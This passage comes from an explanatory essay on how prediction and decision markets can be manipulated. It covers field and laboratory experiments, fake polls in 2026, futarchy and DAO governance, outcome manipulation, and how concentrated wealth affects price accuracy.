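The real traders on Manifold also had very little to gain. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move by 5 points, and 200 units were worth a 2-dollar donation to charity. In a market like the one above, a trader who knew that the true chance was 50 percent could expect to earn about 5 units, or 5 cents for charity, by pushing the price from 55 back to 50. Automated programs make many of the trades on Manifold and can collect small sums with little effort, but they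 also need a way to tell that 55 is wrong.

Markets mostly recovered faster where the model predicts they would. The table gives the gap between Yes and No markets after a week. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature | Gap where present or above the median | Gap elsewhere | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 4% |
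| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 6% |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 10% |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 19% |

Many Manifold users follow the forecasting site Metaculus, so when a question also appears there, they can compare the market price with a second forecast. Each of these differences is weak evidence by itself. Rasooly and Rozzi also could not assign the features at random, so markets with many traders may recover faster because of their subjects rather than the number of traders.

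Real money made little difference to how far prices recovered. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The 8-point gap between the markets moved up and those moved down shrank to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, the gap closed by 43 percent with redeemable currency and 51 percent without it.

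An error of this size barely affects accuracy. Moving a correct price 5 points in either direction adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its average Brier score, which is less than Polymarket's lead over Silver's model in the House districts of 2026. But a campaign might well pay to see its candidate at 53 percent instead of 48, especially if the effect lasts for weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi think a determined manipulator could do better than they did, by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts. They suspect that one very large bet would do worse, because other traders wouldn't find the new price believable.

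### Manipulators in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and decides which traders get which clues. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in 2006 to test whether manipulators make prices less accurate. Their traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Each half of the traders learned a different amount that it would not pay, so together they knew the answer. In some sessions, certain traders also received a bonus that grew with the median price, so they had a reason to push it up. Prices in those sessions were no less accurate than in the others, because the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go and allowed for it.

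Oprea, Porter and other colleagues then added observers, who saw only the market and guessed what the asset was worth. Its value was either 0 or 100, and each trader received a clue that was right two thirds of the time. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular target. They tried to move the price but did not make the observers' guesses any less accurate. However, they paid for their own trading losses and all had the same target, so each had a reason to let the others make the losing trades.

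Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz replaced the human manipulator with a program that bought early and sold late, whatever the price. The program raised the average price when the asset was worth little and some traders knew this, but it had no significant effect on the last price. It made money, while the human traders lost money on average. So a manipulator does not always subsidize other traders, contrary to what the theory assumes.

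Deck and colleagues designed their market to favor the manipulator. It also had an asset worth 0 or 100, and eight traders who each received a clue that was right two thirds of the time. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, the combined evidence justified a price of 94, and if only five did, a price of 80. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, earning more if they put more on the right one. The manipulator had plenty of cash and knew the asset's true value. Their pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, not on trading profits or losses.

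Under these conditions, the manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled the forecasters. They did so mainly through completed trades, so standing offers, which nobody had yet accepted, remained informative. A forecaster who relied on standing offers on Intrade in 2012 would have been misled, because Trader B worked through them. Deck and colleagues ran only one session with manipulators, so their result depends on how one group of eight traders responded.

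Fear of manipulation can also make a market less useful. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, had laboratory subjects make decisions after watching a market. When manipulators were present, the subjects underused the information in the price. Suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Why the results differ

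A manipulator's power depends on how much money other traders can bet against them. Two dollars moved a Manifold market for weeks, and 375,000 dollars held Intrade's price for 90 minutes. Kalshi claims that its markets are much harder to move. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), the company studied a trader who put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt in a market related to the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and found that the odds moved for only nine seconds. This fits the view that rich markets correct errors quickly, but Kalshi was studying its own market. A trader who buys a lot at once is also easier to defeat than one who keeps replacing offers for hours, as Trader B did.

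How much a manipulator is willing to lose also matters. In the experiments of Hanson, Oprea and their colleagues, manipulators paid for their own losses, so they stopped when moving the price cost more than the bonus. The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiments had no such reason to stop, because they did not pay for their losses.

Other traders also find it easier to correct a price if they know what the manipulator wants. In the 2006 experiment, traders knew that the manipulators wanted a high price, so they could discount it. Manifold's users had no reason to suspect that anyone was pushing prices at random, and a 5-point change looked like an ordinary change of opinion. On Intrade, many people suspected manipulation and could see the enormous offers, but they did not have enough money in their accounts to take them all.

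Finally, traders have to know what the right price is. The traders in the 2006 experiment collectively knew the exact value of the asset. Racetrack bettors see similar races every day, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that they therefore broadly agree on what each horse's odds should be. But in a Manifold market on whether a company will release a new AI model by June, even a well-informed user may be unable to say whether 50 or 55 percent is closer to the truth. In Deck and colleagues' market, only the manipulator knew the answer, and the other traders had weak clues.

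These explanations fit the results, but the experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Nobody has run a randomized experiment like Rasooly and Rozzi's in a market with hundreds of millions of dollars in it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size might last longer in such a market, because reversing it would cost more and traders may take a very expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something.

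### The fake polls of August 2026

Someone who wants to move a price can also give other traders false information and let them do the buying. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published invented polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race, the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the governor's race in Nevada. The Los Angeles poll showed the mayor, Karen Bass, leading her challenger, Nithya Raman, by about 12 points. Bass promoted it on social media, and the *California Post* reported it as real. A few days later the firm admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the results were fake.

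*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a Bass contract on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the firm's post. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favor within minutes. Trading had been thin, and the typical trade that week was under 10 dollars. The other two polls attracted little attention and had no visible effect on prices.

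The journalist David Dayen followed the prices for longer. On Kalshi, Bass's price peaked at 67.2 cents, then fell when the poll was exposed as fake. On Polymarket, her price rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 cents four days after it. Some of this rise may have had other causes, since there is no similar market without a fake poll to compare it with. Kalshi's spokesman said that "the markets barely reacted at all," and used the episode to argue that markets filter out misinformation. But Kalshi's own price rose when the poll appeared and fell after a newspaper exposed it, so reporters seem to have done at least some of the filtering.

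*The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne left the Median polls out of their averages because the firm would not explain who ran it or how it had done its work. Peoples and colleagues quote FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, who admitted that a more skillful forger could have given plausible answers to her questions. A fake poll that entered the averages would also affect the models, and so the traders who rely on them.

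It is unclear whether the forger was trying to manipulate the markets. Reporters identified him as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old who called the polls "a short-term social experiment" and said he had placed no bets on the races. Michigan Public, citing two people with knowledge of his trades, reports that Kalshi found an account in his name but no bets on those races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously.

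Dayen does not believe him, and argues that nobody would have any other reason to publish a fake poll. That claim is too strong, because people also invent things for attention, to help a candidate or to embarrass journalists. In October a second firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted to using fabricated data. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that this firm also called its work an experiment, meant to expose the weaknesses of polling. Dayen concedes that the trading records show no obvious sign of a large purchase followed by a sale.

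The profits would probably have been modest in any case. Dayen found one $6,000 bet on Bass around the time of the poll, and nothing links it to Prakash. If that trader had bought at 61 cents and sold everything at the peak of 70, the gain would have been about $885 before fees. The trader would also have had to find buyers for more than 9,800 contracts in a market where people usually traded less than $10 at a time.

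## What changes when the forecast affects a decision or the event itself?

A manipulator usually loses money by creating a false price, because other traders profit from correcting it. But when someone uses the market to make a decision, a manipulator can create a false price without losing money.

### Decision markets and refunds

A decision market forecasts the result of each available option. The operator lists one contract per option, chooses the option with the best price, and refunds all bets on the others, since nobody will learn how they would have turned out. Robin Hanson proposed the idea and called government by such markets futarchy.

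In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers and wants a project finished on time. One contract pays 1 dollar if developer A finishes on time, with a refund if A does not get the job. The other does the same for developer B. If A's contract costs 60 cents, B's costs 80 cents, and both prices are right, the manager should hire B.

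A friend of A wants A to get the job. If both markets use the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 100, the friend can push B's price down to 59 cents by spending 30.45 dollars on No contracts. In an ordinary market, this trade would lose 10 dollars on average. But here the manager hires A and refunds the 30.45 dollars, so the friend loses nothing, and the project is 20 percentage points less likely to finish on time.

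Another trader could stop the friend by raising B's price back to 80 cents, and would expect to make 10 dollars by doing so if B got the job. The friend is therefore safest trading at the last moment.

Traders who don't care who gets the job can have the same incentive. Suppose one of them knows that A's chance of finishing on time is 70 percent. The trader can expect to make $2.16 by raising A's price from 60 to 70 cents, but only if the manager hires A. If the trader is honest about both developers, B gets the job and the trader earns nothing. The trader can get A hired and keep the expected profit by also pushing B's price down to 69 cents.

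Refunds also weaken the incentive to correct an honest mistake. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* gives the example of a contract that is refunded if a particular candidate loses a two-way presidential race. The contract costs 50 cents but should cost 80. If each candidate is equally likely to win, the chance of a refund is 50 percent, so the expected gain is 15 cents a contract instead of 30.

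### Choosing at random

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can ensure that traders report honestly if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best price. Chen and colleagues went further and proved that a risk-neutral trader who thinks just about the current trade always does best by reporting what he or she believes only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices.

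To see why, suppose A has no chance of getting the job at the final prices, and two traders agree about B but disagree about A. Neither will be paid for a forecast about A, so any given report earns both of them the same amount on average. If one trader's honest report pays more, the other should copy it. If the two reports pay the same, neither trader has a reason to prefer their own honest report.

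When every option does have a chance, the operator can restore honesty by dividing each payment by the probability of the option that was chosen:

Payment = ordinary payment / probability of choosing that option

The expected payment is then the same as in an ordinary market, no matter how the trade affects the decision. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. If the friend pushes B's price down to 59 cents, B still has a 5 percent chance of the job, and if B is hired, the friend's gains and losses on B are multiplied by 20. The friend's expected loss is 0.05 × 20 × 10 dollars, or 10 dollars, the same as it would be without refunds.

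The friend may be willing to pay that. The theorem covers only traders with no outside interest in the decision. Creating a false price costs money again, but a trader who has such an interest may still have a reason to do it.

This honesty also costs the decision-maker money. Hiring the worse developer 5 percent of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time by an average of 1 percentage point, which costs 1,000 dollars if finishing on time is worth 100,000 dollars. The operator's largest possible loss also rises. In a market that opens at 50 cents, it is normally 69 dollars, but it rises to 1,386 dollars if an option has a 5 percent chance of being chosen and 6,931 dollars if it has a 1 percent chance. As that chance approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit.

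Traders also face larger risks. Someone who raises A's price from 60 to 70 cents would normally lose 29 dollars if A got the job and finished late, but would lose 575 dollars if A had only a 5 percent chance of being chosen. Many people would refuse such a bet even if it were profitable on average.

Finally, the manager has to follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior," because managers prefer to hire faster developers. If traders expect the manager to ignore the draw, they can again manipulate the market at no cost.

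Random choice would also help with a problem that arises even when everyone is honest. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices do not show what a decision would cause. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time if an interview goes well and a 40 percent chance if it goes badly, and the two are equally likely. B's chance is 70 percent. If traders expect the manager to hire A only after a good interview, A's contract is worth 80 cents. A manager who relied on that price and skipped the interview would choose A over B, even though A's overall chance is only 60 percent. If the manager hired by lottery, A would get the job after bad interviews as often as after good ones, and the contract would be worth 60 cents.

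### An experiment with two urns

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people exploit refunds. Participants traded online in two markets, one for each of two urns, and knew whether 32 or 68 of each urn's 100 balls were black. A computer then drew a ball from one urn. Its goal was to draw a black ball, and it chose the urn using only the final prices. Participants earned about $2.50 on average and had no stake in the choice beyond their trading profits.

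In the first experiment, each participant traded alone. Some manipulated prices when they could profit from it, but this had little effect on decisions. The worse urn had the higher price 21.8 percent of the time when the computer always chose the higher-priced urn, compared with 17.4 percent when the computer drew from both urns and there was no decision to influence.

Another version of the rule made the computer likely, but not certain, to choose the urn with the higher price. This did not reduce manipulation, and because of the added randomness, the computer chose the wrong urn 40.2 percent of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should just follow the price. But the theory requires dividing payments by the probability of each choice, and they do not describe doing this. Their figures also imply that the computer followed the price only about two thirds of the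 time. If it had done so 95 percent of the time, it would have chosen the wrong urn about 24 percent of the time.

Teschner and colleagues report that manipulation disappeared in their second experiment, in which participants traded in pairs. A second trader should make manipulation riskier, but the evidence that it disappeared is weak. They estimate that the incentive to manipulate changed the combined pricing error in the two markets by −0.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −10 to +9. That interval includes the increase of almost 6 points that they found when people traded alone. They also cite experiments by Gimpel and Teschner in which traders did have an outside interest in the decision and manipulated prices.

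### Organizations that decide by market

Some organizations now make real decisions this way. Most are DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), which run on blockchains and whose members hold tokens somewhat like shares. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026.

MetaDAO has used decision markets since November 2023. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* explains that each proposal has two markets in MetaDAO's own token, one that applies if the proposal passes and one that applies if it fails. The proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth more with it than without it. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* describes how traders get refunds. They exchange their dollars and tokens for "pass" and "fail" versions. After the decision, the versions that match it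 convert back and the others become worthless, which in effect cancels every trade in the market for the outcome that didn't happen.

In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, the founder recalls a proposal by Ben Hawkins to buy 50,000 dollars' worth of tokens below the market price. Hawkins spent 250,000 dollars trying to pass it, much of it to push up the price in the pass market. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. Solana Compass presents this as proof that futarchy resists manipulation. It shows that other traders can defeat a manipulator, but not that trying is expensive, because MetaDAO's rules would have canceled Hawkins' trades in the pass market when the proposal failed.

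A 2026 forum post, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, works out when manipulating a decision market would be profitable. Someone asks a DAO for 1 million dollars for useless consulting. If the proposal passes, a token will be worth 98 cents instead of 1 dollar, but the proposer keeps the pass price at 1.02 dollars, just high enough for approval. The proposer therefore overpays by 4 cents for every token that skeptics sell. If they sell 10 million, the proposer loses 400,000 dollars and gains 1 million. Skeptics would have to sell 25 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If the proposal fails, the proposer gets the trading money back and loses only the cost of submitting the proposal.

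Someone replying to the post doubts that this would work in practice, because one successful raid would lead traders to expect more. If they thought the token would be worth 92 cents after the proposal passed, a proposer who bought 10 million tokens at $1.02 would lose the whole million. This defense depends on traders believing that one bad decision makes others more likely, which the post's author disputes.

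In 2025, Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, tried using a decision market to award grants. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters used play money to predict how much each of 22 projects would increase the value of deposits on the network. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Those five forecasts totaled about $239 million, which was around $200 million too high. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, was forecast to add $59 million but added nothing.

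Optimism suspects that some people inflated forecasts to win grants for their favorites. It also blames the markets' starting values and the use of play money, which let people exaggerate without risking real money, so we can't tell from the results how much manipulation there was. Inflated forecasts do less harm if they are all inflated equally, because the ranking stays the same. A grants council chose two of the market's five projects, and the market's other three choices grew by about 32.5 million dollars more than the council's other three. Most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth.

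### Traders who can bring the event about

A trader may also be able to change the event directly, as employees can when they bet on their own company's deadlines. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model employees who bet on whether a project will succeed and can also help or hinder it. Those who bet on success help, and those who bet on failure hinder. Each increases the effort until

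marginal cost of effort = (q − p) / A

where q is the employee's belief, p is the price and A is the employee's risk aversion. A negative value means hindering.

Suppose two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 50 and 20 percent. The model gives a price of 33 cents. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, the optimist works 25 percent harder to help the project than the pessimist does to hinder it. The project becomes slightly more likely to succeed, but eight ninths of their combined effort cancels out. At prices above 50 cents the pessimist works harder, so in this two-person case the market moves the project's chances toward 50 percent.

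The price in this model is still a sensible probability because it accounts for everyone's efforts. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that this depends on their assumption that traders' appetite for risk does not change with wealth. They also assume that no single trader can move the price.

Chakraborty and Das drop the second assumption in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of an instructor. An automated market maker sells a contract that pays the average of their two ratings, where a good rating counts as 1 dollar and a bad one as nothing. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, and then both submit their ratings. If Bob does not trade, he rates honestly.

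If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude without talking. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, Alice raises the price from 50 to 80 cents and gives a good rating. Bob then raises it to $1 and also gives a good rating. Alice makes $47.00 and Bob makes $22.31, which together is the most the operator can lose. Alice stops at 80 cents because above that price Bob would earn more by giving a bad rating and moving the price back to 50 cents. If she expects Bob's opinion to be unfavorable, they both give bad ratings and drive the price to zero.

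If Bob is unlikely to trade, the price is informative. Suppose Alice is sure he will stay out and thinks there is an 82 percent chance that he will give a good rating. She gives a good rating herself, which guarantees that the contract will pay at least 50 cents, and moves the price to her honest forecast of 91 cents. Others can usually work out her private opinion from that price, although her rating may not match that opinion. But under the logarithmic rule, this kind of equilibrium exists only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that Bob will not trade.

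When Alice and Bob collude, the final price and the average rating are both 1 dollar, so the Brier score is zero. Yet Bob's opinion affected neither his trade nor his rating, and both students may have thought the instructor was poor, as long as Alice expected Bob to disagree with her. The price is accurate because the traders made it come true, not because it pooled what they knew. Someone who only wants to know the rating can still rely on the price, but it doesn't help someone choose a course.

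Accuracy scores don't show whether traders predicted an event or helped cause it. Company markets have beaten experts' forecasts, but employees who bet on a deadline can also work to meet it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, list "traders with ulterior motives" among the problems such markets face. People who set personal goals on Manifold could also work to meet the goals they bet on. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to find out whether the event would have been as likely without the market.

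*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares Bitcoin trading before and after Polymarket launched a contract in February 2026 on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone who held the contract could change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the final ten seconds of each period, and part of the resulting price change then reversed.

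Dai and colleagues studied the 1,600 or so periods with the most unusual last-second trading. When that trading went against a side with at least a 90 percent chance, the favorite lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. This alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because any large last-second trade can change the result, whatever its motive. Stronger evidence came from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began using Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds. In the 79 days before the change, the 921 accounts they classed as manipulators made 7.4 million dollars in the suspicious periods. In the next 79 days, the same accounts made 8,000 dollars. Some decline was likely anyway because the accounts had been picked for their earlier profits, but the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared too.

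### Prices that voters and donors see

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) leaves large elections out of its model because no trader can decide a national election alone. But a published price might influence many people at once. Donors may give more to a candidate who seems able to win, and supporters may stay home if the result looks certain.

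The earlier result that a devoted supporter bets like anyone else assumes that betting cannot affect the event, and it would no longer hold if betting could. If buying contracts raises the published price, and a higher price raises the candidate's chance of winning, each contract also gives the supporter a benefit equal to the value they place on victory times the increase in that chance. A supporter who values victory at $1 billion should be willing to lose up to $2 million to raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

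A false price is also less profitable to correct if it influences voters. Suppose a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a manipulator holds the price at 60 cents until election day. If the price doesn't affect the vote, a skeptic who bets against the candidate can expect to gain 10 cents a contract. If it raises the candidate's chance to 52 percent, the expected gain falls to 8 cents. The manipulator's expected loss on each contract falls by the same amount.

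But a high price could also backfire by making supporters complacent, so a manipulator may not know which way to push the price. Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's elections chief, worries that lopsided odds could depress turnout, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). His worry is not evidence of an effect, and nobody has shown that the Romney trader of 2012 affected the vote either.

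There is better evidence that prices affect how some people react to a result. In June 2026, Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary after prediction markets had favored him to reach the next round, and right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud. Some of their posts on X carried paid-partnership labels. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official results and said it would drop any who claimed without evidence that an election was rigged.

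The more people see a price, the more a manipulator can gain by moving it. Kalshi and Polymarket both have partnerships with news organizations. Polymarket's partners include Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal* (Yoon, 2026, *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*). A presidential market may be too expensive to move for long, but a thinly traded market on a local race can cost much less to move, and its price can still appear on the news.

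## What does concentrated wealth do to accuracy?

A trader who only wants a profit can also move a price a long way if they have much more money than everyone else. Whether this makes the forecast better or worse depends on how much that trader knows.

### Counting dollars instead of people

At price p, a trader with logarithmic utility, wealth w and belief q wants w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts. Someone with ten times as much money therefore buys ten times as many contracts on the same belief. The market balances when these demands add to zero. Since p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, that requires

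Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − p) = 0

p = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The price is the wealth-weighted mean belief. He and Treich rewrite it to separate average opinion from the effect of unequal wealth:

p = mean belief + Cov(belief, wealth) / mean wealth

The covariance, Cov, is positive if richer traders tend to think the event more likely than poorer traders do, negative if they tend to think it less likely, and zero if wealth and belief are unrelated.

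Suppose 99 traders have 100 dollars each and put the chance of an event at 40 percent, while one trader has 9,900 dollars and puts it at 70 percent. The mean belief is 40.3 percent. The covariance between wealth and belief is 29.1 dollars, and dividing it by the mean wealth of 198 dollars gives 14.7 percentage points. Adding this to the mean belief gives a price of 55 cents. At that price, the large trader spends 3,300 dollars on 6,000 Yes contracts, and each of the others buys about 61 No contracts.

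If the true chance is 70 percent, the large trader's money has cut the error from about 30 points to 15. If the true chance is 40 percent, it has raised the error from almost nothing to 15 points. Subtracting the true probability from every belief gives a general formula:

Error in the price = mean error + Cov(error, wealth) / mean wealth

Unequal wealth therefore makes the forecast less accurate only if richer traders' errors move the price further from the truth than the average trader's errors would.

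That can happen by bad luck even when rich traders are no worse at forecasting. Suppose all 100 traders make independent errors of about 10 points. If they are equally rich, most of the errors cancel and the price typically misses by 1 point. If one of them has half the money, the price typically misses by 5 points, as it would with only four equally rich traders.

The formula also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, but a trader with half the money would make less by doing so. If all trades take place at a single price, the large trader in the example does best to stop buying at about 50 cents, because buying more would raise the cost of every contract. A rich trader who wants a profit therefore has a reason to move the price less than the formula predicts.

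### Why richer traders may know more

Someone who plans to bet 5 million dollars has much more reason to spend a weekend studying polls than someone who plans to bet 50. Siemroth (2014) builds a model on this idea in *Why prediction markets work*. Each trader has a budget and a starting opinion, and can do research before betting the whole budget on one side. The research gives a Yes or No answer, and more effort makes that answer more likely to be right.

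Suppose one unit of money in the model is 1,000 dollars and a contract costs 50 cents. An undecided trader with 400 dollars puts in effort worth 40 dollars and is right 60 percent of the time. With 1,000 dollars, the trader puts in effort worth 250 dollars and is right 75 percent of the time. Anyone with 1,800 dollars or more puts in effort worth 810 dollars and reaches the model's accuracy limit of 95 percent.

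Traders with extreme opinions may do no research. Someone who is 90 percent sure of an event expects to win 90 percent of the time by betting on it, so research that gives the right answer 75 percent of the time seems worthless to them. Most traders who do research have opinions close to the price.

Siemroth calculated the price for several budgets and sets of starting opinions. The table shows some of his results for an event that happens, so a higher price is a better forecast.

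| Center of starting opinions | No research | Budget of 500 dollars | Budget of 1,000 dollars | Budget of 5,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 cents | 20 cents | 22 cents | 44 cents |
| 50% | 50 cents | 51 cents | 57 cents | 87 cents |
| 70% | 66 cents | 67 cents | 71 cents | 93 cents |

These results show that more money per trader improves the forecast, but they do not measure the effect of inequality, because everyone in a given market has the same budget. Siemroth argues that inequality helps because richer traders do more research and have more influence on the price, so the best-informed opinions count most. He accepts that this can fail if richer traders start out with less accurate opinions.

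Research mistakes are also a bigger problem when very few people have most of the money. Siemroth's model has so many traders that their mistakes cancel out. But if one trader has half the money and commissions a single misleading poll, nothing cancels the mistake. On the other hand, a market of small traders may never commission a poll at all. A 100,000-dollar poll adds a third of a percent to the cost of a 30-million-dollar bet, but costs 50 times as much as a 2,000-dollar bet.

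### How betting moves money to better forecasters

Wealth can also come to go with knowledge because good forecasters win money from bad ones. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. A trader who thinks a contract is too cheap should spend this share of their wealth on it:

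(q − p) / (1 − p)

Someone who thinks a 55-cent contract is worth 70 cents should spend a third of their money on it. A trader with logarithmic utility makes the same bet, so the price is again the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

A Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. In the earlier example, the large trader's 9,900 dollars becomes 12,600 if the event happens, which raises their share of all the money from 50 to 63.6 percent. If the event does not happen, their wealth falls to 6,600 dollars and their share to 33.3 percent.

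Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer initially thought the large trader and the small traders were equally likely to be right. After seeing the event happen, the observer would put the chance that the large trader was right at 63.6 percent. The market price therefore takes the outcome into account even if no trader changes their beliefs. If each trader applies their earlier belief to the next event of this kind, its price will be 59 cents after a Yes and 50 cents after a No.

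Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the market with its best trader by using log loss. This is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, so a lower total is better. For any trader who starts with a share wᵢ of the money, they prove that

market's total log loss ≤ trader's total log loss + ln(1/wᵢ)

The proof uses a trader's share of the money, which grows when the trader forecasts better than the price. After any number of events, this share is wᵢ × e^(market's loss − trader's loss), and it can never be more than 1.

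If the best forecaster starts with half the money, the market's total loss can exceed that forecaster's by at most 0.69, however many events there are. If the best forecaster is one of the traders with 100 dollars, the limit is 5.3, or about 0.005 per event over 1,000 events. A bad initial distribution of wealth therefore matters little in the long run, as long as a good forecaster starts with some money.

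### When winners are not the best forecasters

This result needs a long series of events, and traders who neither add money nor take it out. Election markets are very different.

Presidential elections are too rare for the process to work. Suppose one group of Kelly bettors thinks the favorite has a 60 percent chance in every election, another thinks 54 percent, and 54 percent is correct. The better forecasters' wealth typically grows only 0.7 percent per election relative to the others'. If the two groups started with equal wealth, the better forecasters would need about 310 elections, or more than 1,200 years, to become ten times as rich as the others.

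New bettors also join the market at each election with money they did not earn by forecasting. A banker or cryptocurrency investor can influence the price more than someone who has predicted elections well for 20 years, although success in those fields may be weak evidence of skill at reading polls.

Even in a long series, a trader needs to bet sensibly as well as forecast well. A trader who stakes everything on every favorable contract will eventually go broke, and one who bets very cautiously will have little influence on the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show the effect of caution with traders who bet only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. These traders act as if they had moved their beliefs part of the way to the market price, and their wealth counts toward the price in proportion to the fraction they bet. If the 99 small traders in the example bet a fifth of the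 recommended amount while the large trader bets all of it, the price rises from 55 to 65 cents.

When traders bet cautiously, the price also depends more on recent results than on old ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a 50 percent chance. When the traders followed the Kelly criterion in full, the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far. When they bet a fifth as much, the price kept swinging in response to recent results.

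### How unequal are real markets?

Trading on Polymarket is extremely concentrated. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues counted 3.1 million accounts in records from November 2022 to August 2026 and found that the most active 1 percent accounted for 79.2 percent of the money traded. The Gini coefficient was 0.962, on a scale where 0 means every account trades the same amount and a value close to 1 means one account does almost all the trading.

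These figures do not measure how unequal traders' wealth is. As on Kalshi, frequent traders can account for much of the volume without being rich. One person can also split a fortune across several Polymarket accounts, which makes trading look less concentrated than it is. A figure for the whole exchange cannot be used to tell whether one trader dominates a particular contract.

Profits are also concentrated. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, estimated the profits of 1.54 million Polymarket accounts in 2026, up to October 17. About 69 percent lost money, and the top 1 percent made 89 percent of all profits. This could mean that money is moving to skilled forecasters, but a few people who bet large sums and got lucky would produce a similar pattern.

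Skill is hard to detect because many bets depend on the same event. In Jia and Sun's simulations, 12.5 to 39.4 percent of the accounts identified as skilled by statistical tests that ignored this were, on average, not skilled. The share fell to about half a percent with tests that allowed for the connections between bets.

Comparing the number of bets with the amount of money can also mislead. In any balanced market, most of the money goes to the favorite because its contracts cost more, as with Trump on Kalshi. According to an often repeated story about the 2016 Brexit referendum, most of the money backed Remain, the favorite, but most individual bets backed Leave, which won. Bookmakers' records would be needed to confirm this. Even if it is true, it would mean that the average bet on Remain was for more contracts than the average bet on Leave, and would not show that Remain's backers were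 richer or worse informed.

### The French trader of 2024

The best-known case of a rich trader moving a price began in October 2024. Donald Trump's chances on Polymarket had usually been about 4 points higher than on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. In the second half of the month, the gap grew to as much as 13 points. Four accounts were betting heavily on Trump. Polymarket investigated and found that all four belonged to one Frenchman, who had bet more than $45 million, according to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Says the Four Whales Betting Big on Trump Are Actually Just*.

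Many people suspected manipulation. Rajiv Sethi, who had studied the Intrade trader of 2012, told *The Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely explanation for Trump's high price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* recounts that he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after learning more about the identity and motive of the trader betting on Trump.

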